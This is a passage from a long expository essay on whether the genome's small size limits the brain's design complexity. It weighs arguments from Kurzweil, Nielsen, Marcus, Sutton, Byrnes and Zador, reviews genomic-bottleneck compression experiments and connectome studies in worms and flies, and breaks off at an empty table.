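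The book repeats the byte counts of 2010 and adds that much of the brain's share of those bytes serves the biological needs of neurons rather than their information processing. In his 2001 essay on Edge, Kurzweil had remarked that the compressed genome was smaller than Microsoft Word. In 2012 he still thought the brain's design was less complex than many existing programs, but he put more emphasis on how such a small design could work. In his view, the cortex consists of one kind of module repeated some 300 million times (he had said a billion the year before), and the copies come to differ "through learning and experience". He quotes Dharmendra Modha of IBM, who expected variations across the cortex to be refinements of a single "canonical circuit".

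Kurzweil's example from computing was Watson, the IBM program that beat the champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Allen considered such systems brittle and thought scientists had assembled Watson's knowledge piece by piece. Kurzweil replied that Watson, like the brain in his account, had picked up most of its knowledge from experience, by reading documents such as Wikipedia.

### Nielsen's comparison with chimpanzees

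Michael Nielsen asked in 2015 whether there might be a simple algorithm for intelligence. In the appendix to *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, he points out that in the sixteenth century only a foolish optimist would have expected a few principles to explain the motions of the sun, moon, planets, comets and stars, yet Newton's theory of gravity explained them all and the tides as well. The brain might be similar. To estimate how complicated its principles could be, he compared human DNA with that of chimpanzees:

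- The two genomes differ at about 125 million of their roughly 3 billion base pairs.
- At two bits each, that is 250 million bits.
- If half of the difference concerns the brain, 125 million bits remain, or about 16 million bytes.
- Nielsen's figure for a full connectome, 70 quadrillion bits, is 560 million times as much.

English text carries about one bit per letter, so Nielsen's 125 million bits correspond to about 25 million words, or thirty copies of the King James Bible. No single person could master that much, but he thought a group of specialists might understand it together.

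Nielsen's estimate of the genetic difference could be too low or too high. Two bits can specify a letter, but a list of differences must also give each one's location. About 35 million of the 125 million letters that differ are single-letter changes, and specifying where each one falls among three billion letters takes about eight bits. Specifying the new letter takes another bit and a half, so these changes alone take some 330 million bits, more than Nielsen allowed for all the differences. But most of the changes do not affect the organism. If at most 15% of the genome matters, and DNA that matters changes more slowly than the rest, fewer than 50 million of those 330 million bits can matter. The raw count is also uncertain. When geneticists completed the ape genomes in 2025, they found that more than a tenth of the sequence does not line up one to one between species, though much of that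 is repetitive DNA.

The comparison with the connectome has a larger problem. Nielsen's 125 million bits are a conditional description length, because they specify a human brain only for someone who already has a description of a chimpanzee's, whereas the 70 quadrillion bits describe a human brain from scratch. A programmer starts without the chimpanzee description and must also specify what the two species share, so the earlier comparison with the whole genome is fairer.

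Nielsen acknowledged that chimpanzees are remarkable thinkers and that human brains might be only a minor upgrade, but he guessed that the most interesting principles of human thought lie in the DNA that differs. It is at least as reasonable to guess that they lie in the shared DNA. A human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's and has the same main parts, and a small number of genes that prolong cell division in the embryo could account for much of the extra size. If so, the short list of genetic differences consists mostly of instructions to make more of something.

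### Ferrets that saw with the auditory cortex

Nielsen did not think the genome alone could show that the algorithm was simple, so he looked for other evidence. His best evidence was a ferret experiment that Mriganka Sur and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2000.

In newborn ferrets, the nerve fibres from the eyes are still growing into the brain. Sur's team removed some of the places where these fibres normally end and cut the path that carries signals from the ears. The fibres from the eyes then grew into the relay station that normally passes signals from the ears to the auditory cortex. As the ferrets matured, the auditory cortex received signals from the eyes instead.

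In a normal visual cortex, neurons respond to edges tilted at particular angles, and the preferred angle changes gradually from one place to the next, forming an orientation map. (Nielsen mistakenly describes the neurons as responding to the direction a light comes from.) The rewired auditory cortex also developed an orientation map, although a less orderly one. Sur's team had also trained the ferrets to respond differently to lights and sounds. When a light appeared where only the rerouted fibres could detect it, the ferrets gave the response they had learned for lights.

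The auditory cortex evidently has no fixed program for sound alone. One learning procedure, given different input, may produce much of the difference between sensory areas. Nielsen warns that the tests covered only crude visual abilities and that the ferrets cannot report what they saw. The disorder in the map may also mean that the auditory cortex kept some of its own wiring. Both areas are parts of the cortex, so the experiment provides no evidence about the many regions outside it, such as those that control breathing or hunger.

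### Room for Minsky's society

The AI researcher Marvin Minsky believed that intelligence has no central principle. In *The Society of Mind* (1986) he described the mind as a large collection of simple processes, or "agents", each doing a different job. He later supported this view with anatomy, pointing out that the brain has hundreds of regions with different internal structures, and that many of them have demonstrably different functions. Nielsen adds evidence from studies of human universals. People in every culture have music, dance, pronouns, verbs and swear words, which might mean that specialised machinery for each is built in.

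Nielsen was not convinced, because many different structures can arise from one underlying principle, as the orbits of comets and planets do. But he could not offer such a principle for the brain.

The genome is too large to settle this disagreement. The measurements in the earlier table put the brain's share of the DNA that matters at between 8 and 95 million bytes. If the brain had 500 regions whose designs had nothing in common, each could have between 16,000 and 190,000 bytes, or roughly 600 to 7,600 lines of code at Kurzweil's 25 bytes a line. Minsky's society would fit within those limits, so the genome's limited size makes sharing between regions useful but not necessary.

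Nielsen admitted that his preference for a simple algorithm was a prejudice. He liked the idea mainly because optimists try things that pessimists don't. He didn't believe anyone would ever write an intelligent program of a thousand lines or fewer, but he thought researchers should act as though someone might. A thousand lines at 25 bytes each is 25,000 bytes, several hundred times less than the lowest estimate of the brain's share of the genome. The genome argument therefore neither supports the expectation of a program that short nor rules one out.

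### LeCun, Marcus and how much to build in

By 2017 neural networks had become the dominant method in AI, so what to build into them was a practical question. On 5 October that year, Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, debated Gary Marcus in New York. The NYU Center for Mind, Brain and Consciousness announced the event as *Does Artificial Intelligence Need More Innate Machinery?* LeCun expected general mechanisms for learning from the environment to matter most, while Marcus thought systems without more built-in structure would remain limited.

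Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, gave the dispute a formula:

cognition = f(a, r, k, e)

Here a stands for innate algorithms, r for innate ways of representing things, k for innate knowledge and e for experience. A completely blank slate would have no r or k and almost no a. Marcus proposed ten things to build in, including representations of objects, places and causes, and a capacity to weigh costs against benefits. He later thought he should have added time. When the moderator, the philosopher David Chalmers, asked LeCun about the list, LeCun answered that none of the ten had to be innate.

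Even LeCun's position requires some innate structure. Marcus cites the no free lunch theorem, which shows that no learning method is best for every problem. Any method that generalises from examples must favour some patterns over others, so a cannot be zero.

Marcus's main case study was AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that had learned to play Go better than any human by playing against itself. DeepMind described it as starting from a blank slate. Marcus pointed out that its programmers had built in knowledge of the game by supplying the rules, a method of searching through possible moves and countermoves, and a way to exploit the symmetry of the board. They also drew on knowledge of chess when they left the symmetry out of the chess version, since a rotated chess position is not equivalent to the original.

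He also thought that a program able to play both board games and Atari video games would probably need more built-in machinery than a program that played only one kind. In November 2019 DeepMind announced MuZero, which used a single algorithm to learn both kinds of game, including the information it needed about the rules. LeCun might have expected that the rules did not have to be built in, but DeepMind's programmers had still built in the search.

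### Few genes and much structure

In his account of the debate, Marcus drew his biological evidence from what newborn animals can do and how brains assemble themselves, not from the size of the genome. He cited a study of mice whose synapses could not transmit signals. Experience reaches the brain mainly through synapses, yet these mice had brains with the normal basic structure at birth. This is good evidence that genes can lay out a brain without instruction from the senses, but it does not show that the layout contains knowledge of objects or causes.

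Marcus had dealt with the number of genes in an earlier book, *The Birth of the Mind* (2004). Some biologists, notably Paul Ehrlich, had argued that people have too few genes to fix much of their behaviour, so most of it must come from experience. Marcus replied that genes work in combination, like rules, and do not each stand for one piece of the brain. Ten controlling proteins, each present or absent, can distinguish 1,024 kinds of cell, and one rule can act in millions of cells at once. He concluded that a small number of genes could build much innate structure.

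Ehrlich and Marcus could look at the same genome and disagree because built-in structure can be very cheap to describe. LeCun's most famous invention, the convolutional network, is a good example. It assumes that an edge or an ear looks the same wherever it appears in a picture, so it applies one small set of weights at every position. Here are two ways to write a layer that turns an image of 32 by 32 points into a grid of 28 by 28, using PyTorch, a widely used library for neural networks:

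```python
nn.Linear(1024, 784)
nn.Conv2d(1, 1, 5)
```

The first connects every input to every output and assumes nothing about images. It has 802,816 connection weights to learn. The second is convolutional and has 25. The version with more built-in knowledge is two characters shorter, so anyone who saw only the length of the program could not tell which one a nativist had written. (Both lines rely on the library for the rest, but the code behind them is short in either case.)

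Built-in structure mostly reduces the experience a system needs to learn. In February 2018, the Stanford researcher Abigail See moderated a discussion between LeCun and the linguist Christopher Manning. LeCun called structure a "necessary evil", while Manning called it a necessary good. According to See's *deep learning structure and innate priors* (2018), LeCun claimed that a network without built-in structure would work just as well but take longer to train. He noted that the brain has no built-in convolution and still learns to detect edges. Manning replied that the right structure lets a system learn from less data, and at a more abstract level.

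A Google team tested something close to LeCun's claim in 2020 with the vision transformer, a network with far fewer built-in assumptions about images. It did slightly worse than convolutional networks of similar size when trained on about a million pictures, but better when trained on 300 million. LeCun was largely right about what is possible with enough data, and Manning about how much data that takes. A child cannot look at 300 million labelled pictures, so built-in structure that reduces the experience needed for learning would have been an evolutionary advantage, and the genome has plenty of room for it.

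### The bitter lesson

In March 2019 Rich Sutton, a computer scientist who helped found the study of how machines learn by trial and error, published a short essay called *The Bitter Lesson*. He argued that researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision had repeatedly built their own knowledge into programs. This helped for a while, but general methods that could take advantage of more computing power, above all search and learning, eventually overtook these programs. Sutton recommended that researchers build in only the methods a program needs to discover things for itself.

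Sutton draws his evidence from the history of computing, but his advice resembles the later form of the genome argument, in which a short procedure and a lot of experience produce an intelligent adult. The parts correspond roughly as follows.

| Brain | Artificial neural network | Where the match is poor |
|---|---|---|
| Genome | Training code, including the network's layout and learning rule | The genome may also hold the results of earlier learning |
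| Experience | Training data | A child acts on the world and partly chooses what to look at |
| Synapses | Weights | Many synapses form in useful patterns before birth; weights usually start as random numbers |
| Evolution | Researchers' trial and error | Evolution tested whole animals over hundreds of millions of years |

The first row matters most. A new network with random weights can do nothing useful, but a young ibex can climb a cliff soon after birth, so its genome must contain more than a general learning rule. Over many generations, natural selection kept the genetic variants of ibex that didn't fall, so the genome came to contain information about cliffs. In this respect, the genome is more like the result of a long training run than the code that started it.

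Marcus objects to calling evolution a form of learning. He argues that if the word covers evolution, it covers everything that either side believes in, and one might as well say that rocks learn their shapes. The name makes no difference to the genome argument, because whatever evolution put into the genome takes up part of the same 775 million bytes.

Those bytes do limit how far the genome can resemble a trained network. If all the DNA that matters, at most about 115 million bytes, stored only synapse strengths at one byte each, it would cover about one synapse in a million, so the genome could hold only a highly compressed summary of a trained brain. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador drew that conclusion in the same year as Sutton's essay and used it to argue for more innate structure.

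Even if the genome consisted entirely of training code, Sutton's lesson would not follow from its size. That lesson is about which research strategy works best as computers get faster. The genome's size shows, at most, that some short procedure works when combined with a body, a human upbringing and years of brain activity.

### Learning rocket engineering

Steven Byrnes, who defended the genome limit in the 2025 discussion about machinery in the womb, preferred to argue for a simple algorithm from what people can learn, and didn't think genome size was the strongest argument. Humans can become rocket engineers, although rockets played no part in their evolution. An algorithm made of special tricks for ancestral problems would have no trick for rocket engineering, so the brain must have a way of learning that works on unfamiliar subjects.

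Byrnes accepts the possible objection that rocket engineering resembles toolmaking or tracking an animal, but thinks the resemblance supports his argument. These activities share very general features: patterns tend to recur, things consist of other things, and what happens in one place depends mostly on what is nearby. If the brain's learning algorithm assumes little more than that, he doubts that it can be impossibly intricate.

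Byrnes does not claim that the entire brain is simple. Some part of it specifies exactly which muscles to contract to vomit, for example, but nobody needs to understand that part to build a machine that learns engineering. This restriction removes from the problem many of the specialised regions that Minsky had in mind. It also makes the ferret experiment more relevant, because Byrnes expects to find the general algorithm in the cortex.

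The argument is persuasive that the brain's learning algorithm is general, but less so that it is short. A completely general learning procedure can be tiny. For example, a program of a few lines can try every possible program, starting with the shortest and giving each a limited time, until one fits the data, but it would never learn engineering in practice. A brain has to learn from a few years of experience using a modest amount of energy, and nobody knows how many extra assumptions and shortcuts that requires. They might include several of Marcus's ten items, because a learner who already understands objects, causes and quantities has a large head start in engineering.

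Rocket engineering is also the work of many people. Students learn the results of centuries of mathematics and experiment from books and teachers. Similarly, most people do arithmetic using memorised sums of single digits and a procedure for carrying that they learned at school. So the innate algorithm has to be able to acquire other algorithms from people who already have them, which is less demanding than inventing them all.

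The genome limits how many of these extra assumptions there can be, because they share its space with everything else innate in the brain, such as the instructions for vomiting. But a reader in the discussion with Byrnes warned against picturing the genome as an elegant Python program. Evolution may have packed many separate ideas into it, with no comments and no divisions between them. The same tens of millions of bytes could hold either one learning rule and a large amount of biological housekeeping, or thousands of unrelated devices that happen to work well together.

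## 2019 to 2026: Zador's genomic bottleneck and the experiments it led to

Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, uses almost the same arithmetic as Kurzweil to argue that brains contain a great deal of innate structure. In *A critique of pure learning* (2019), he argues that animals become competent so quickly because they are born able to do most of what they do, not because they have a powerful learning algorithm that may still be undiscovered. Evolution has wired their brains for these abilities, he argues, and because the wiring is much too large to write out in DNA, the genome must hold it in compressed form. Zador calls this mismatch the genomic bottleneck. He cites Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* once, for the singularity, and does not mention its byte counts.

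### Listing every connection

To list a human brain's wiring one synapse at a time, Zador uses the same round numbers as Nielsen: 10<sup>11</sup> neurons and 10<sup>14</sup> synapses, at 37 bits per synapse. The list comes to 3.7 × 10<sup>15</sup> bits, some 600,000 times the size of the genome. (Zador puts the shortfall at a million or more, slightly above what his own figures give.)

The list can leave out the order of a neuron's thousand targets, which makes no difference. This saves about 8.5 bits per synapse but lowers the ratio only to about 450,000. Recording each synapse's strength would add a few bits, but Zador leaves strengths out because synapses are probably too noisy to have very exact ones. His colleague Alexei Koulakov gets a ratio of 400,000 for the cortex, according to Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory's *The next evolution of AI begins with ours*.

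The genome of the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* is large enough to hold a full list of the connections between its neurons. The worm has 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses. Nine bits are enough to identify any neuron, so the list takes 63,000 bits, or about 8,000 bytes. The genome has about 100 million base pairs, which at two bits each is 25 million bytes, about 3,000 times the size of the list. The human genome is only about 30 times larger than the worm's, but a human brain has over 300 million times as many neurons. A genome the size of ours, used for nothing else, could list the connections of about 340,000 neurons with a thousand synapses each, which is more neurons than a fruit fly has but fewer than a honeybee has.

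Zador also mentions the marbled lungfish, whose genome is more than 40 times the size of a human's. Since animals can evolve much larger genomes, he suggests that the small size of ours may be an advantage. This is weak evidence, because large genomes consist mostly of repetitive DNA. Cells can clearly carry far more DNA than ours do, but the lungfish doesn't show that selection could keep that much of it functional. Even a genome of that size would be about 15,000 times too small to hold a list of the human brain's connections.

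### Skills that animals are born with

This arithmetic is equally consistent with a brain that starts out randomly wired and learns everything, because random wiring takes very little information to specify. It therefore doesn't show that brains have much innate structure. Zador bases his case for innate structure on behaviour.

Zador starts with how little time animals have to learn. One AI system for answering questions about pictures had trained on more than ten million labelled examples. A child would have to ask a question every three seconds, day and night, to get as many answers in a year. Yann LeCun and others therefore expected children to learn mostly from unlabelled experience, which is much more plentiful. Zador doubts that even a very clever algorithm could learn fast enough, because a colt walks within hours of birth and a spider is born ready to hunt.

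Mouse burrowing is better evidence because researchers have separated the effects of inheritance from those of upbringing. Lachi, Huang and colleagues describe the experiment in *Stochastic Wiring of Cell Types Enhances Fitness by Generating Phenotypic Variability* (2024). Oldfield mice build long burrows with an emergency exit, while closely related deer mice build simpler burrows without one. Oldfield pups raised from birth by deer mice still build burrows like those of their biological parents.

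In 2013 Jesse Weber, Brant Peterson and Hopi Hoekstra crossed the two species and traced the difference in tunnel length to three regions of the genome and the presence of an escape tunnel to one. So it may take very little DNA to change an innate behaviour. But both species already know how to dig, and the genes for that are among those they share, so the cross doesn't show that burrowing itself takes so little DNA to specify.

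Lachi and colleagues also mention an experiment in which researchers blocked all neuronal activity in fish during development. As soon as activity resumed, the fish could swim and respond appropriately to what they saw. They could not have learned this behaviour. The experiment therefore adds evidence about behaviour to Marcus's example of mice with silent synapses, whose brains had a normal layout.

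Other abilities are only partly innate. Rats have neurons called place cells, each of which becomes active when the animal is in a particular spot. Together, these cells form a map of the rat's surroundings. Pups form such a map the first time they explore outside the nest, so the tendency to make maps is innate, but the rat has to learn what goes on each map. Zador thinks face recognition in people works similarly, and perhaps language too.

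Zador explains why evolution would favour this mixture. If one species performs at 98% of its adult level from birth and another starts at 50% and needs a month to catch up, more of the first species will survive that month. But innate skills help only with what stays the same for many generations. A fruit-eating animal could inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it would still have to learn where the local fruit grows.

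The evidence is strong for mice, fish and spiders but much less complete for people. Zador himself calls humans an outlier because they spend so long learning. Babies can tell faces apart soon after birth, but that does not show how much of an adult's ability to reason or plan was in place by then.

### Training as evolution and learning combined

If animals inherit so much, training an artificial network from random weights has to supply both what an animal gets from evolution and what it learns in its lifetime. Zador suggests that this training could be called "supervised evolution" about as accurately as "supervised learning."

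Zador sees two nested loops in animals. In the inner loop, an individual learns by changing its synapses. In the outer loop, natural selection changes the genome over generations. Selection can't adjust synapses directly, only the rules for wiring them, and those rules have to be compact. Zador thinks the need for compactness may favour rules that work for many purposes, and points out that the visual and auditory cortex have quite similar wiring. AI researchers who reuse a trained network for a new task usually copy most or all of its weights, so nothing forces them to find such rules.

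The idea has had some influence on AI research. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024), which Zador co-wrote, includes an "evolutionary curriculum" among its proposals. Developers would try to build in safe behaviour by retracing the natural course of evolution.

Zador went further in 2019 and concluded that only a machine structured much like a brain could do what people do. He wrote then that neural networks did not come close to a four-year-old in language or reasoning. They have since surpassed four-year-olds in both without any genomic bottleneck, so his advice to engineers has held up less well than his account of animals.

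### A small network that wires a large one

Koulakov, Shuvaev and Zador (2021), in *Encoding Innate Ability Through a Genomic Bottleneck*, used artificial networks to test whether useful wiring can pass through a bottleneck, which Zador's paper had not done. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) describes the final version.

The experiment uses two networks. A large one, which stands for the brain, performs a task such as reading handwritten digits. A small one, which stands for the genome, generates the large one's weights. For the digits, the procedure is as follows:

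1. Give every neuron in the large network a label of ten binary digits. There are 784 input neurons, one for each point of a 28-by-28 picture, and their labels encode the point's row and column. The 800 neurons in the middle layer are simply numbered. The ten output neurons stand for the digits 0 to 9.
2. Start the large network with random weights and train it briefly, on 10,000 pictures.
3. Train the small network to predict the resulting weights. It takes the labels of two neurons, 20 binary digits in all, and outputs one number, the strength of the connection between them.
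4. Replace all the large network's weights with the small network's predictions. (Only the ten output neurons' thresholds stay uncompressed, because a network to generate them would be larger than they are.)
5. Train the large network again from these weights, and repeat the cycle 500 times.

At the end, the small network generates the weights once more, and the researchers test the large network without further training. They call the result its innate performance.

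The repetition matters because there are many sets of weights that can read digits, and most of them follow no pattern that a small network could reproduce. Each cycle pulls the large network towards weights that are both useful and regular. Shuvaev and colleagues write the goal as minimising

J = E<sub>0</sub>(G) + γH(G)

where E<sub>0</sub>(G) is the large network's error before training, H(G) is the amount of information in the small network, and γ sets how much a shorter description is worth. In practice they chose a size for the small network and then reduced the error as far as they could.

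### Results and failures

| Task | Numbers in the large network | Numbers in the small network | Compression | Before training | Uncompressed network, fully trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 1,973 | 322-fold | 94% correct | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 613 | 1,038-fold | 79% correct | 98% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs in ten categories) | 1,369,738 | 14,958 | 92-fold | 76% correct | 89% |
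| BeamRider (video game) | 3.3 million | about 900 | about 3,500-fold | Nearly full score | – |
| HalfCheetah (simulated running) | 6,092 | about 1,200 | 4.9-fold | Close to full score | – |

Guessing would give 10% on either set of pictures. Shuvaev and colleagues also tested whether the small network helped only by producing weights in a good range. When they shuffled the generated weights among the connections, performance on the digits fell to the level of guessing, so it depended on which connection got which weight.

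In the running task, a network controls the joints of a simulated cheetah and gets a reward for moving it forward quickly. Networks that started from random weights often learned to make the cheetah tumble along or slide on its back. The compressed networks made it run normally from the first attempt, perhaps because odd movements are harder to compress. When the researchers raised gravity by half, both kinds of network performed badly at first, but the compressed networks adapted much faster than uncompressed ones that had learned to tumble or slide.

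Shuvaev and colleagues hoped that the bottleneck would extract features useful for related tasks. But a network that started with compressed knowledge of digits learned to recognise pictures of clothing slightly more slowly than one that started with random weights, apparently because it had to unlearn the digits first.

Compression also did not speed up learning in the photograph task. The compressed networks started at a higher level and then improved along the same curve as the others, as if they had already had some training. This head start is an advantage for a newborn animal, but Zador had also expected innate wiring to help animals learn rapidly.

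Transfer worked better from the photographs to pictures of house numbers. When the researchers transferred only the first layer, which detects simple features, the compressed version reached 50% accuracy in 3.2 passes through the data, compared with 4.8 for a direct copy of the weights. Transferring only the last two layers made learning slower than starting from random weights. Compression evidently kept what the first task required, and whether that helped with the second depended on how similar the tasks were.

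### How much there was to compress

The ratios in the table are large partly because the large networks were oversized. In *Complex computation from developmental priors*, Barabási, Beynon and colleagues (2023) trained a simpler network for reading digits, with no middle layer and 7,840 weights, and it was 93% correct. Shuvaev and colleagues needed 1,973 numbers to reach 94%, which is roughly a fourfold saving over the simpler network, compared with 322-fold over the large one.

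A brain may be oversized in the same way, and if so, much of its wiring needs no exact description. But the compression ratio for a digit-reading network doesn't indicate how far a brain could be compressed. Koulakov says technology cannot yet match the 400,000-fold compression that the brain implies.

Shuvaev and colleagues have a theoretical reason to think the method could extend to much larger networks. Labeling N neurons takes only log<sub>2</sub> N binary digits per neuron, so 37 digits are enough to give every neuron in a human brain its own label. The smallest possible generating network therefore grows only with the logarithm of N. However, such a small network can produce only very regular wiring, and nobody knows how large a generating network would need to be to produce a working brain.

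### Labels and the cost of making them

The 2024 experiment does not count the information needed to label its neurons. This is reasonable when measuring description length, because a few lines of code can produce the labels, which are coordinates and consecutive numbers. In a growing brain, however, each neuron has to acquire its own combination of molecules, and the instructions for that are also in the genome.

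Barabási and colleagues counted this cost. In their model, the table X records how active each gene is in each neuron, and a smaller table O records how strongly the products of any two genes promote or discourage a connection. Together they determine every weight:

W = XOX<sup>T</sup>

The weight W<sub>ij</sub> between neurons i and j is the sum of X<sub>ia</sub>O<sub>ab</sub>X<sub>jb</sub> over all pairs of genes a and b. Training changes W only by changing X and O.

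When every neuron had its own entries in X, the method achieved little compression. The simple digit reader needed nine genes to reach its full accuracy of 93%, and the two tables then contained about 90% as many numbers as the weights they replaced. With one gene, the tables contained under a tenth as many numbers as the weights, but accuracy was only about 25%.

Barabási and colleagues then placed the neurons on a grid and made each gene's activity peak at one point and fade with distance, much as chemical gradients do in an embryo. Each gene now takes three numbers per layer (two for its position and one for its spread), however many neurons there are. The simple reader reached over 80% accuracy with less than 2% of the original numbers. A larger one with a middle layer also reached over 80% at about 4,000-fold compression, which by their formula is around 160 numbers, or about ten genes.

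This is much better than the 79% at 1,038-fold compression that Zador's group had reported, but it isn't clear that the biology explains the improvement. Barabási and colleagues also tried an encoding that multiplied a fixed table of random numbers by a small learned table, and it did about as well on the larger digit-reading network. Reading digits may need few adjustable numbers, whatever scheme generates the weights. On the photographs, a network with gradients was 52.5% correct, against 50.6% for an ordinary network with the same number of adjustable parameters, so gradients gave only a small advantage.

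A real brain could get its labels from the way it grows. *Constructive connectomics* describes how dividing cells form a family tree whose branches leave gradients of gene activity across the tissue. Growing nerve fibres could follow these gradients. The cells have to divide anyway, so the labels would need few extra instructions.

Barabási and colleagues also tested whether a compact set of rules can prepare a network to learn. They chose rules by how well the network could tell apart five unfamiliar written characters after one example of each and two small adjustments to its weights. A network compressed tenfold got 90.5% right, and one compressed a thousandfold got 83.2%. An uncompressed network prepared the same way got 89.5%, so the preparation probably mattered more than the compression. The 2024 experiment did not reward its small network for producing a fast learner.

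### Connections left to chance

All these encodings produce the same network every time, whereas genetically identical animals differ in their wiring. Lachi and colleagues allowed for this variation. They sorted neurons into types, and their artificial genome stores an average connection strength and a spread for each pair of types. Each network's weights are random samples from those distributions.

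On digits and photographs, the random version performed worse than the 2024 method at low compression but better at high compression. In running tasks, randomness clearly reduced performance. Even without compression, when a layer had as many types as neurons, the networks earned only about 75% of the ordinary network's reward with a simulated ant and 45% with the cheetah. Performance fell sharply below about 16 types.

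Lachi and colleagues think random wiring can still benefit a population. They drew 100 networks from one artificial genome and tested them on ants with normal and lengthened legs. The networks varied a good deal in how well they controlled each body. This variety takes up no space in the genome, and it might let some individuals cope if conditions changed.

### Repeated modules and growing brains

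*Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to a network built from copies of one module, which is how Kurzweil imagined the cortex. The network is trained on two tasks. In the first, it reads a stream of ones and zeros and reports whether the last n digits contain an odd or even number of ones, for every n up to some limit. In the second, it reports whether the latest digit matches an earlier one.

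A module of 20 to 80 neurons first learns the case of two digits. The researchers then copy the module, keep the copy's internal connections fixed, and give it the case of three digits. They repeat this for each additional digit. Only the links from each module to the next and the output connections still need training. In half the experiments, the researchers adjusted every link directly. In the other half, a small network generated each link from the positions of the two neurons it joins and the module's number. They ran each design eight times at each module size.

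For sequences of 40 digits and modules of 80 neurons, there are 38 sets of 6,400 links, or 243,200 links. Hamidi and colleagues describe a generating network that needs roughly 3,000 numbers, including learned labels. The generated links were also much more regular than links trained directly. Two to four basic patterns were enough to reconstruct 90% of their variation across modules, compared with 21 to 26 for the directly trained links.

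The networks with generated links were also less affected by random changes to those links, at least when the modules had fewer than 60 neurons. This comparison is less certain, because the researchers added noise of the same size to both kinds of network although the two kinds had weights of different scales. The generating network could be slow to start learning, depending on its random initial weights. The odd-or-even task is also unusually well suited to a compact rule, since every module has to perform the same operation on the previous module's output.

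These experiments all found their compact rules using gradients, which show how each number should change to reduce the error. Natural selection involves no such calculation. The 2024 experiment is also unrealistic because it writes what the large network has learned back into the small one, as though a parent's experience could pass into its DNA. Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge both problems. Neither affects the description length, since the rules are equally short however they were found, but the experiments don't show that evolution could find such rules.

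In *Learning Time-Varying Connectomes for Stable Behavior Across Development*, Fehrman, Morra and Naumann (2026) evolved small generating networks instead of training them with gradients. Over 200 generations, they tested a population of 100 networks and bred the better ones with random mutations. Each generating network takes the positions of two neurons and the age of the brain, and outputs whether the neurons connect and how strongly.

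They also required the brain to work while it was still growing. In one simulated animal it grew from 80 to 164 neurons (not counting those for sensing and movement), and in the other from 20 to 296. The animals had to turn and swim with moving stripes, or find a light. Generators that evolved with only the youngest or only the oldest brain usually failed at other ages. Those that evolved with several ages did much better, and three ages were often enough to perform well at the ages in between. Some brains came to depend on neurons born later, while others worked just as well without them.

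Evolution by mutation and selection can therefore find a compact rule that wires a changing brain, at least when the brain has a few hundred neurons and performs simple tasks. Fehrman and colleagues specified when each neuron appeared and where it went, so this generator did not have to encode the neurons' positions either.

### Kurzweil's limit with innate skills inside it

Zador's account fits within the limit Kurzweil proposed. Even an elaborate innate skill has to come from wiring rules in the genome, so it counts towards the same total as the rest of the brain's design.

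There is probably room for many such skills. At four bytes each, the 1,973 numbers that generate the 94% digit reader take up about 8,000 bytes. The lowest earlier estimate of the brain's share of the DNA that matters is 8 million bytes, enough for a thousand generators of that size even if they had nothing in common. Building a web surely takes more information than reading digits, but a spider doesn't need a thousand separate skills of that complexity, and real skills would share much of their wiring.

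Zador's account also allows for a general learning algorithm. One of his examples of a short rule for wiring a network is to state the rules of Go and ask for the network that plays as well as possible, which is an instruction to learn. A genome could contain a rule like this for the cortex and detailed instructions for the circuits elsewhere that control fear, walking and feeding.

Zador's evidence conflicts with the idea, which Larry Page and others thought likely, that the brain's share of the genome is mainly one simple learning algorithm. If much of that share summarizes what helped earlier animals survive, it may be short but still very hard to find. Evolution needed hundreds of millions of years and, by Zador's estimate, quadrillions of animals to produce it. Someone building a machine might be able to leave out the parts about nests and predators, but would have to replace any parts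 that help a child learn, either by studying brains or by training the machine on much more data than a child gets.

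## 2019 to 2026: what brain maps show about how closely genes fix wiring

Zador's argument relies on wiring that follows inherited rules, while Kurzweil's relies on much of it being free to vary. Brain maps can test both. To make one, researchers cut a brain into very thin slices, photograph them with an electron microscope, and trace each fibre from slice to slice. With several maps, they can count how many connections recur. Genes do not fix a connection that only some genetically identical animals have. A connection they all share may be innate, but they may also have acquired it from similar surroundings.

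### Eight worms with one genome

Witvliet, Mulcahy and colleagues (2021), in *Connectomes across development reveal principles of brain maturation*, mapped the brains of eight *C. elegans* worms, from newly hatched larvae to adults. The worms were genetically identical and grew on the same food at the same temperature. About 43% of the connections in the adult brain were stable, meaning every worm had them at about the same relative strength. Another 14% changed with age in the same way in all the worms. The remaining 43% were present in some worms and missing in others.

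The variable connections were mostly weak, averaging 1.4 synapses each compared with 6.6 for the stable ones, so they made up only 16% of all synapses. They were most common among the outputs of modulatory neurons. These neurons release chemicals that spread to many cells, so they may not need precise targets. Motor neurons, which have to reach particular muscles, varied least.

The worm's genome is thousands of times larger than a full list of its neural connections, so lack of space can't explain this variation. Natural selection could apparently have fixed many more of the connections but hasn't, perhaps because the weak ones make little difference.

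The worm's genes seem to fix which fibres lie next to each other. Nearly all the contacts between fibres in the adults already existed at hatching, and new connections were more likely to form at larger contacts. A rule that fibres connect to their neighbours, especially those they touch most, is short and would produce similar but not identical brains.

The worms differed even more in fine detail. *Emergence of clustered synapses during the development of a nervous system* reports that genetically identical adults share only about 40% of their clusters of neighbouring synapses, or about 50% counting only neuron pairs joined by more than a few synapses.

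Some connections, however, are shared between species. *Comparative connectomics of two distantly related nematode species* compares ten maps of *C. elegans* with maps of two *Pristionchus pacificus* worms. Connections found in all twelve animals involve 88% of neuron classes. Chance is unlikely to keep producing the same connections in both species, so genes probably specify them.

### Two halves of a fly's brain

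In *Whole-brain annotation and multi-connectome cell typing of Drosophila*, Schlegel, Yin and colleagues (2024) sorted the 139,255 neurons in FlyWire, the first complete map of an adult fruit fly's brain, into 8,453 cell types. A cell type is a class of neurons with similar shapes and connections. More than half of the types they could match between flies have just one neuron on each side of the brain.

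Researchers compared the FlyWire brain map with the hemibrain, an earlier map of about half the brain of another female fly. They also compared the left and right sides of the FlyWire brain, which share a genome and have had nearly the same experiences. Here a connection means any link from one cell type to another, even a single synapse.

| Comparison | Share of connections that recurred |
|---|---|
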